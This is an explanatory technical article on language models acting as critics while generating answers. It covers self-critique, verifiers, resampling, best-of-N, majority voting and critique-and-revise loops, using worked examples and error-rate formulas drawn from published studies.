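# Language models as critics during generation: self-critique, critic-guided search and the reliability of the critic

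## What a critic does while a model is generating

A large language model answers a question by continuing its text a small piece at a time. A critic is a language model that judges all or part of an answer before the system returns anything to the user. A model's first attempt is often not the best it could produce, so the system can use the critic's judgement of several attempts, or of one unfinished attempt, to decide what to keep, rewrite or drop. The critic may be a different model, but often it is the same model given a new instruction, and researchers call this self-critique or self-verification.

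### Why one question yields different drafts

The small pieces are tokens: words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues set out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024):

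p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token depends on the ones before it, so two drafts that diverge at one word can end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, and repeated runs give essentially the same draft. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 to generate one answer per problem and 0.7 to generate a hundred.

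In one problem from GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, Heather buys two packs of razors. Each pack holds four razors and costs $4, the shop has a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and she has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the cost of each razor in cents. She pays for one pack, less the coupon, so eight razors cost $2, or 25 cents each. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) print a draft by PaLM-2-L, a Google model of that year, that mistakenly includes the price of both packs. It subtracts $2 from $8 and divides the remaining $6 by eight to get 75 cents. They sampled 64 answers to each problem of this kind. For the razor problem, the right answer appeared 0.93 times as often as the most common wrong one, so a single draft from this model was almost as likely to give the right answer as that wrong one.

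### Generator, critic and oracle

The model that writes the draft, or the next step of it, is the generator; many papers say "solver". Papers often call a critic that returns only accept or reject a "verifier" or "discriminator". The generator and the critic both work at inference, after training has ended, so the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. If a critic catches the mistake over the razors, the generator is still just as likely to answer 75 cents in a new session. The critic changes only which text the system returns. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between refining outputs at inference and updating a model's parameters. Developers may have trained the critic beforehand, and they can use its verdicts as training data later.

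In practice, an ordinary program selects which model to call next. In a small example from Welleck and colleagues, the program prompts a model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then gives the same model all ten and prompts it to pick the best. The last call is the critic, and it uses tokens and time like any other call.

An oracle is a judge that has the true answer. Researchers use one in experiments to find out how much a perfect critic could achieve. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws 64 solutions per problem and counts how often at least one is right, which is the ceiling for any method that picks one of the 64. In use there is normally no oracle, because someone who already had the answer would not need to ask the model for it.

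### What a verdict looks like

The simplest verdict a critic can return is a label, such as "reject" for the 75-cent draft. It can also return a score, say 0.2 for that draft and 0.8 for one with the answer 25 cents, which allows a ranking. Or it can write a critique that identifies what is wrong and where. Luo and colleagues used worked examples to prompt PaLM-2-L to critique its own razor draft. The model wrote that the second pack was free, recomputed the price as $2 over eight razors, and ended with the label "incorrect".

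A label is easy to convert into a score. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether an answer contained flaws. Instead of sampling a yes or a no, they used the probabilities of both words to compute Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]). With 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.2 on "No", the score for "flawed" is 0.75. A written critique is harder to score. Their models had to write one even for a perfect answer, so a critique alone was not evidence of a flaw, and they used a separate yes/no question to determine whether the answer needed criticism.

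### What the system does with it

A critic can be used to choose among finished drafts. Suppose the generator writes four drafts of the razor problem, with the answers 75, 25, 75 and 50 cents (the last draft leaves out the coupon). The critic scores each draft, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the critic scores them accurately, that is the second draft, the only correct one. The system discards the others without repairing them. If all four drafts had answered 75, even a perfect critic could not have selected a correct one.

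*Revising.* Here there is only one draft, with the answer 75. The critic writes that Heather pays for one pack, not two. The program gives the question, draft and critique to the generator, which writes a new draft that subtracts $2 from $4 and divides the remaining $2 by eight razors to get 25 cents each. Revising can produce a right answer that was in none of the earlier drafts. But if the critic finds fault with a correct draft, the generator may make it wrong.

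*Steering a search.* The critic scores partial answers while the generator is still working. For example, the generator has written that two packs hold eight razors, and it proposes two next lines, "she pays for two packs, $8" and "she pays for one pack, $4". The critic scores both, the program drops the first, and the generator extends only the second. This way the program discards one wrong line instead of a whole draft. But the critic has to judge each step without seeing where it leads, and if it rejects the good line, the search loses the right answer.

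### Two ways to be wrong

A critic can accept a wrong draft or reject a correct one. The example here uses 100 drafts from a generator that is right 60% of the time, and the critic's verdicts are invented but not unusual. Here and in most experiments, "correct" means that the final answer is right, though Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

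| | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts | All drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Critic rejects | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong drafts that the critic accepts, which in this table is 16 of 40, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects, 6 of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted drafts that are correct, 54 of 70, or about 77%. The other 23% of accepted drafts are wrong. This figure is lower than the false acceptance rate because it divides the same 16 drafts by all 70 accepted drafts instead of the 40 wrong ones.

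Precision is the measure that matters to someone who sees only accepted drafts. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) show that if a system keeps sampling until the critic accepts a draft, its accuracy approaches the critic's precision, given unlimited attempts. They call the difference between that precision and the generator's unaided accuracy the verifier gain. In the table it is 77 minus 60, or 17 points.

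The critic's own accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is a much poorer guide. In the table it is 78%. If 90 of a generator's 100 drafts are correct, a critic that accepts all of them is 90% accurate. But its false acceptance rate is 100% and its precision is 90%, the same as the generator's accuracy, so the gain is zero. A critic that accepts 72 of the 90 correct drafts and 1 of the 10 wrong ones is only 81% accurate, yet nearly 99% of the drafts it accepts are correct.

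The reason is visible in the formula for accuracy, which *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) gives in equivalent terms. With p for the generator's accuracy, FAR for the false acceptance rate and FRR for the false rejection rate:

accuracy = p × (1 − FRR) + (1 − p) × (1 − FAR)

precision = p × (1 − FRR) / [p × (1 − FRR) + (1 − p) × FAR]

As p approaches 1, there are so few wrong drafts that the critic's failure to notice them barely affects accuracy. Precision exceeds p exactly when 1 − FRR is larger than FAR, meaning that the critic accepts correct drafts at a higher rate than wrong ones. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores checkers on essentially the difference between these two rates, so a checker that always accepts or always rejects gets 0, however good the generator is.

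This problem occurs in practice. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge solutions by Polaris-4B, a small reasoning model, to problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, when GPT-4o saw only the text after the model's thinking, its judgments were 73.0% accurate, but it rejected only 34.4% of the wrong solutions. Based on their figures, roughly three quarters of the solutions were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have been about as accurate. GPT-4o was still useful as a filter, because it accepted 85.1% of the correct solutions and only about 66% of the wrong ones. By the formula above, keeping only the solutions it accepted would raise the share that are correct by four or five percentage points.

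Critics differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable verifiers, lists a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also lists a trained scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, with rates of 2.0% and 39.2%. If both kept those rates on a generator that is right 60% of the time, 79% of the answers the language model accepted would be correct, compared with 98% for the scoring model. But the scoring model would accept only 37 drafts in 100, so the system would have to write nearly three drafts for each one it returned, compared with fewer than two for the language model. A false rejection just adds computing time, as long as the generator can produce another correct draft, but a false acceptance makes the system return a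 wrong answer. The comparison probably makes the scoring model look better than it is, because the wrong answers it was tested on were deliberate corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The idea of a trained critic goes back to Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a generator on school problems, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled every solution by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 drafts and the system returned the one the second model scored highest. They expected this to work because verification is, they wrote, "a simpler task than generation in general". A year later Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to write critiques in words, mainly of summaries, to help human evaluators find flaws.

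An example problem from Cobbe and colleagues shows how checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad; how much does Jeff get? Without a critic, their largest generator set up an equation, made a mistake solving it and answered $100. Checking that answer doesn't require an equation. If Jeff has $100, then Brad has $25, and together they have $125, which is too much. With a critic choosing among drafts, the large system returned the correct $80. With a smaller generator and critic, the highest-scoring of a hundred drafts gave Jeff $400, which the same check would have ruled out, though perhaps none of the drafts was right. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their critics often relied on coarse heuristics rather than thorough checking, because a critic much smaller than the generator still worked remarkably well.

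The answer to the razor problem is harder to check. Substituting 25 cents back into the problem still requires deciding again how a buy-one-get-one-free offer affects the bill, and a model that misread the offer while solving may well misread it while checking. Luo and colleagues give the strictest form of this concern, that a model aware of the flaw would not have written the faulty answer.

A model can sometimes catch its own mistake because a draft is only one sample from the answers it might give. In the razors example, the same model wrote the right answer almost as often as its most common wrong one, and a second look caught the mistake. But if the model lacks a fact, or misreads a question nearly every time, its critique has nothing to correct the draft with, a limit that *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. Medical images are a hard case of this kind, because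 the model must check a proposed finding by looking for the same finding again. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models checking such images accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'.

Checking can even be harder than solving because, as Yin and colleagues point out, a checker has to recognise every valid solution, while a generator needs only one. They asked models to write programs that check the work of software agents. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 19 models in their main comparison, wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations. The list left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, and the checker rejected all nine valid solutions in the test because they used it.

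## Choosing among finished answers

How much harm a critic's mistakes do depends on how the system uses the critic's judgments. In the simplest method, resampling, the generator writes drafts one at a time, and the system returns the first one the critic accepts. In best-of-N, the generator writes N drafts and the system returns the one with the highest score, as in the razor example. Both methods have to outperform majority voting, which uses no critic and returns the most common final answer.

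### Resampling until the critic accepts

The accuracy of resampling approaches the critic's precision because after every rejection the generator starts again with the same odds. Write a for the generator's accuracy, T for the share of correct drafts that the critic accepts (1 − FRR), and F for the false acceptance rate. A draft is correct and passes the critic with probability aT, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − a)F, so the earlier formula becomes

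precision = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

Subtracting a gives the verifier gain, which simplifies to

gain = precision − a = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

As long as F is above zero, the gain shrinks towards zero when the generator is almost always right or almost always wrong.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of its correct drafts and a fraction F of its wrong ones. If F is 0.3, the critic accepts 54 correct drafts and 12 wrong ones out of 100. Precision is 54/66, or about 0.82, which is 22 points above the generator's accuracy. If F is 0.7, the critic accepts 28 wrong drafts, so precision falls to 54/82, or about 0.66, and the gain is only 6 points. Accepting every correct draft would raise the first critic's precision only to 0.83, but halving F to 0.15 would raise it to 0.90.

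Real systems limit the number of attempts. Write s for the denominator of the formula, the chance that the critic accepts any given draft. As Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows, the chance of returning a correct draft within N attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

With F at 0.3, s is 0.66, and the chance is 54% after one attempt, 72% after two, 79% after three and 81% after five. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the limit is 82%.

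### More drafts do not remove false acceptances

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on short Python tasks. The critic was the original set of unit tests from each of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. These tests run the code on sample inputs, and the paper used them to accept or reject drafts. It then used much larger hidden test sets to check whether the accepted drafts were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded every number down to an integer. The function passed because the original tests contained only integers, and generating more drafts doesn't fix that gap in the tests.

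Accepted drafts from weaker models were wrong more often. If a weak model's accepted drafts are correct less often than a single draft from a strong model, no amount of resampling will let the weak model catch up. Several of the models tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o. The weaker models' lower precision follows partly from the formula, since precision falls as a falls, even when F stays the same. Iyengar found on three code benchmarks that F rises with the generator's ability, meaning that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. The stronger models can still have higher precision because they write far fewer wrong programs.

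Problems differ in practice, but the formula treats them all alike. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval with a simple model that has two types of task. Llama gets 87% of drafts right on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% right on hard tasks, which make up the other 42%. The tests accept every correct draft and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those values, resampling 1,000 tasks gives the following results.

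| Attempt | Tasks still open | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 |
| No limit | | 716 in total | 284 in total |

An evaluator who checks one draft per task and counts all the accepted ones together gets a pooled precision of 559 out of 669, or 84%. But resampling each task until the critic accepts a draft gives only 72% correct answers. The critic accepts drafts of easy tasks more often, so they make up 78% of the accepted drafts in the pool. Resampling returns one answer per task, so hard tasks make up 42% of the answers, and only 37% of accepted drafts on those tasks are correct. The two figures agree when problems are alike, but otherwise pooled precision can overstate the accuracy of resampling. Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain correlated well with actual gains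 from up to ten attempts, but this doesn't rule out overestimates, because a correlation can be strong even if every prediction is too high.

By the third attempt, the critic accepts more wrong drafts than correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts, even if computing is free. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their real samples. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. False acceptances increased much more slowly for Code Llama than for Llama 3.1 70B, though, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

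### Majority voting

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, works because mistakes tend to scatter over many different answers while correct reasoning leads to one. Once the drafts are written, the system only has to compare their final answers. Most of the benefit comes from the early samples. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) found that voting raised accuracy on a set of mixed questions from 70.7% with one sample to 74.6% with 16, while increasing the number to 64 added only another two points.

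With enough drafts, the vote settles on the generator's most probable answer, even if it is wrong. In the earlier razor problem, one wrong answer was slightly more common than the right one, so a vote over those 64 drafts would have been wrong. Iyengar shows that on MATH, a set of competition problems, voting over drafts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct draft reached 98%. This share is called *coverage* or pass@N, and it is the accuracy an oracle would reach by choosing among the drafts. Voting also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers, because two correct programs or essays will rarely be identical.

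### Best-of-N and the highest score

A critic can find a correct draft that a vote will miss because it occurs only once. Best-of-N returns the draft with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. It has no threshold for acceptance and always returns an answer. But when N is large, the chosen draft comes from the extreme top of the scores, where the critic may be much less reliable than on average.

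In an invented example, half of a generator's drafts are correct, and the critic scores them 0.8. Another 48% are wrong in obvious ways and score 0.3. The last 2% contain a subtler mistake that the critic misses, and these score 0.95. The critic looks excellent when it compares one correct draft with one wrong draft, because it scores the correct one higher in 96% of such pairs. But the system returns the highest-scoring of N drafts, so its answer is correct only if at least one draft is correct and none scores 0.95. The probability of this is 0.98ᴺ − 0.48ᴺ, which is 50% for one draft, 88% for five, 36% for fifty and 13% for a hundred. Accuracy eventually falls, even though the generator is unchanged, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a wrong one that scores 0.95.

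Iyengar proves the general version. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the critic's precision at the top of its scale, which is the share of drafts with the highest possible score that are correct. This can be higher or lower than the critic's precision over all accepted drafts, so for some critics best-of-N keeps improving. Cobbe and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy with their trained critic rose up to about 400 drafts per problem and then fell. For the same reason, a critic that labels drafts accurately isn't necessarily good at best-of-N. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also point out this mismatch in their survey of trained critics, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

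### Two hundred drafts and fifty checks

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) reports a strong positive result for self-verification at scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 drafts per question and then checked each draft up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the draft as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and gave a yes or no verdict. The draft's score was the average of these verdicts. When the three best drafts scored within 5% of one another but disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the system returned the draft that won the most pairings.

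The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. The column for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, gives its result from a single draft.

| Benchmark | Gemini, one draft | Vote over 200 | Self-verification over 200 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 428 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 131 |
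| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 95 |

One AIME question shows that a critic can identify a correct answer that voting would miss. The correct answer, 601, appeared in only one of the 200 drafts, and the model scored that draft 0.98. The most common answer, 1, appeared in 124 drafts and scored 0.36. However, another wrong answer scored 0.76, meaning the critic accepted it in about three out of four checks.

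The comparison with o1-preview is weak. Each figure is from a single run, and the difference on the AIME is one question. The o1-preview figures are also published ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran the model themselves, it did worse on the AIME (26%) but better on LiveBench Reasoning (77%, or about 108 of 140 questions, well ahead of Gemini's 97). The improvement over voting is more convincing, especially on the two LiveBench sets. On MATH, the improvement depended entirely on the pairwise comparisons. Without them, self-verification got 457 questions right, fewer than voting.

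They also found that the critic got better with more drafts. They looked only at questions where at least one draft had the right answer, kept the number of checks fixed, and increased the number of drafts. Accuracy rose, even though the critic had more wrong drafts to reject. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct draft that is also clearly and rigorously written, which makes it easier to verify. This is the opposite of the invented example above, but both effects are probably real, because more sampling produces both clearer proofs and more convincing mistakes. Which gets the top score depends on the model and the task. The critic still often failed to pick a correct draft. On a set of spatial puzzles, 96% of the questions had a correct draft among the 200, but the system returned a correct answer for only 47%.

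By their estimate, checking 200 drafts 50 times each for one AIME question takes 130 million tokens, at about 13,000 per check, and costs roughly $650. Discarding weak drafts after ten checks would reduce this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the critic would reduce it to $12.

### More drafts or more checks

With costs like these, the obvious question is whether the same money would be better spent on a larger vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal computing cost. If the generator writes S drafts, the critic checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a draft, the cost in units of one draft is

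C = S × (1 + λV)

Their main critic was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o. They used it to check drafts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for 128 MATH problems. Each check could be twice as long as a draft, so λ was 2. Writing one draft and checking it 32 times therefore takes as much compute as writing 65 drafts, which the system could put to a vote instead.

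The critic matched voting with a quarter as many drafts, but it needed 8 times as much total compute to do so and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that checked its own draft answers to AIME problems, needed less extra compute: 4 times as much to match voting and 16 times as much for a 2.5% improvement. The critic helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned Llama critic almost doubled voting's success rate, though it used 256 times as much compute.

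So voting is the better use of compute until it stops improving, at around 128 drafts in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues didn't equalise compute between the methods, but their results are consistent with this. A vote over 1,000 Gemini drafts got 3 AIME questions right, compared with 4 for a vote over 200, so adding more drafts to the vote would not have closed the gap to self-verification.

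For systems that use a critic, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide a compute budget C between writing drafts and checking them. The best number of drafts grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per draft as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many drafts and 2.5 times as many checks on each.

Later work changes parts of this advice. The earlier critic used a lot of compute because it wrote out its reasoning. A critic trained to return only a score makes λ very small, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found such critics more efficient than reasoning ones at realistic budgets. Iyengar used published drafts and verdicts from seven benchmarks to test fixed rules for dividing a budget, including the exponents and always using the strongest model. He compared them with a method that first estimates the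 critic's error rates and the difficulty of the problems from a small labelled sample. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, while the estimation method came within 0.8 points of the best possible division. Estimating first seems more sensible whenever someone can label a few dozen problems.

Repeated checks can even reduce precision. For example, the earlier critic with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 might accept each correct draft in 90% of checks, accept half of the wrong drafts in 60% of checks, and always reject the other half. A majority vote over many checks would then accept every correct draft, but also every wrong draft that passes 60% of the time. F would rise to 0.5, and precision would fall from 0.82 to 0.75. Extra checks lower the precision limit when they multiply F by a larger factor than T. Iyengar found that language-model critics met this condition on MATH-500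 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight critics, so using a different model as the critic did little to help either.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, found a similar obstacle for best-of-N. They took pairs of one correct and one wrong draft and measured the probability p that a model scores its own wrong draft at least as high as the correct one. They split this error into two parts:

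p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is squared bias, which is large when the critic consistently scores the wrong draft higher. The second is variance, which is large when repeated scoring ranks the drafts inconsistently and zero when the ranking never changes. Averaging more checks reduces the variance, but if the critic scores the wrong draft higher on average, it also makes the critic choose that draft more reliably. In tests with two small models and 128 drafts per problem, variance kept falling with more checking, while bias soon levelled off. The best method still ended an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

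This casts doubt on whether the improvements Zhao and colleagues saw would continue indefinitely, but it doesn't refute their results. Zhao and colleagues used a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the main experiments by Buvanesh and colleagues stopped at the equivalent of three rounds of checks per draft instead of fifty. Their estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error is an extrapolation.

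Letting the critic see several drafts at once reduces bias, as in the pairwise comparisons that improved the MATH result. *V₁* (2026) reports that comparing drafts in pairs beat scoring them individually at the same total budget. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model score drafts in random groups of four, with new groups in each round. This raised the best accuracy on mathematics and puzzles by 2 to 7 points over the strongest alternative, but made little difference on code. Groups of eight increased the bias on code, possibly because the model had too much to compare.

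Better selection would still help the strongest models. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks for software agents, GPT-6 Astra solves 13.0 percentage points more tasks when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds than it does with a single attempt. For Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the difference is 20.9 points. But a system could also use the computing for those extra attempts on one longer attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), which studies when a finished answer is worth checking further, found that a larger initial budget was the most important baseline.

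## Revising an answer after criticising it

Unlike choosing among finished drafts, revision can fix a wrong draft, but it can also make a correct draft wrong if the critic mistakenly rejects it.

It works as a loop with four steps:

1. Draft: the generator reads the question and writes a first answer.
2. Critique: the critic reads the question and the latest draft, and writes down what is wrong with it.
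3. Stop: if the critique finds nothing to fix, or the loop has reached its limit of rounds, the system returns the latest draft.
4. Revise: the generator reads the question, the draft and the critique, and writes a new draft. The loop then goes back to step 2.

One full round takes three calls to a model, and two rounds take five.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same model to draft, criticise and revise an answer, with a different prompt for each step. The prompts contained worked examples in which the critiques pointed to particular phrases in a draft and proposed a specific change. In one case the model had written a function that added up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. It then criticised the loop as slow, suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, and used the formula in the revised function. When revising, the model also saw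 all its earlier drafts and critiques, so that it could avoid repeating a mistake. The cycle of critique and revision ran for at most four rounds.

With GPT-4, the results on five of the seven tasks were:

| Task | Measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | comparisons won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | comparisons won | 3.8% | 36.2% |
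| Writing with up to 30 required concepts | concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The figures in the first two rows show how often judges preferred the first draft or the revision, not how accurate either was. The 49-point difference for dialogue means the revision won about three times as often as the first draft. The paper's headline improvement of about 20 points is an average over these different kinds of measure.

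Revision hardly improved the mathematics answers of any of the three models tested. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, so there was usually nothing to revise. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from mathematics and program optimisation in which revision had failed to improve the draft. The critique misplaced the error in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The generator mishandled good advice in only 6%.

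*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts over after a failed attempt instead of revising it. A generator attempts the task, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short note on what to do differently. The next attempt begins with up to three of these notes in the prompt.

In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the agent had to, for example, examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from desk 1, went to desk 2 to look for a lamp and failed, although the game had listed one on desk 1. The note recorded where the lamp was. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1 and succeeded.

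With these notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over a series of attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Reflexion with GPT-4 solved 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for a single GPT-4 draft. On MBPP, a similar set, it did slightly worse than a single draft, solving 77.1% compared with 80.1%.

The evaluator explains much of this difference. For the programming tasks, the model wrote up to six unit tests, and the system ran them. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. The loop stops as soon as a program passes, so it never corrects these errors. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method 68%. Without the tests, the method solved only 52%, because the model couldn't tell when its program was already right and went on editing it. Both versions of the method differ from GPT-4 alone by only four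 problems, but the direction of these differences fits the rest of the evidence.

### When repairs outweigh the damage

Whether a round of revision helps depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Write a for accuracy before the round, b for the share of correct answers that the round spoils, and f for the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Of all the answers, a(1 − b) were correct and stay correct, and (1 − a)f were wrong and become correct, so

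new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives the change:

change = (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose revision fixes 20% of wrong answers (f = 0.20) and breaks 5% of correct ones (b = 0.05). A generator that gets 50 of 100 answers right then gains 10 correct answers and loses 2.5, so its accuracy rises by 7.5 points. A generator at 80% gains four and loses four, so its accuracy doesn't change. At 90%, it gains two and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The same rates that help a weak generator harm a strong one because the strong one has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

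The share of wrong drafts that revision fixes (f) and the share of correct drafts that it spoils (b) both depend partly on the critic. If the system revises only the drafts that the critic rejects, f cannot exceed the share of wrong drafts that the critic catches, and b cannot exceed the false rejection rate. For example, a critic with a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 10% catches 60% of wrong drafts. If, of the rejected drafts, the generator fixes a third of the wrong ones and spoils half of the correct ones, then f = 0.20 and b = 0.05. Better repairs could raise f to at most 0.60 with this critic.

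If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles where repairs and damage are equal:

limit = f / (f + b)

Here the limit is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Each round closes the same fraction, f + b, of the remaining gap, so accuracy goes from 50% to 57.5%, 63.1%, 67.3% and so on. The starting accuracy affects how long this takes but not the limit. An oracle that stops the loop at the first correct answer sets b to zero, so the limit becomes 100% for any f above zero, even if every revision is a guess.

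Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in the following rounds. The predictions closely matched the results of five actual rounds. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of first answers ranging from 0% to 100% correct, and accuracy converged on the same value each time.

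The assumption of constant rates may not hold for Self-Refine, which keeps the whole history in the prompt. In these experiments the model saw only its latest answer. A model that rereads its earlier judgements may behave differently in round four than in round one. Its bias towards its own work can also grow over successive rounds.

Questions also differ in how easily a wrong answer can be repaired. Suppose a generator answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and 25 of its mistakes are slips while the other 25 come from a misunderstanding it cannot repair. If a round fixes 40% of the slips and spoils 5% of the correct answers, the average repair rate is 0.20 and accuracy after one round is 57.5%, as before. But accuracy after five rounds is 65.8% instead of the predicted 72.9%, and its limit is 66.7% instead of 80%. Yang and colleagues' curves would probably have shown a gap that large, so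 the effect was probably smaller on their datasets. They had not tested the theory on longer multi-step reasoning, where misunderstandings may matter more.

### What happens without the oracle

Several early successes used an oracle in the revision loop. In Reflexion's experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model tried again only when a program found that its answer did not match the correct one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran such loops for up to two rounds, first with the oracle and then without it, leaving the model to decide whether to keep its answer.

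| Model and benchmark | First draft | With oracle | Without oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain disappeared. The oracle had only prevented the model from changing correct answers, which is the case b = 0, and never explained what was wrong with an answer.

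On CommonsenseQA, random guessing after a wrong answer would raise accuracy almost as much as GPT-3.5's revisions with the oracle did. Each question has five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four. A model that picked an untried option at random in each round would find the right one within two rounds half the time. This would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with the oracle.

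Some of the damage came from the prompt. GPT-3.5 worked out correctly that someone who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. The next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, and it wrote that it had made a mistake. More neutral wording did less harm to a stronger model. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. Llama 2 70B still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the same wording. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that revision didn't improve reasoning than that it makes reasoning worse.

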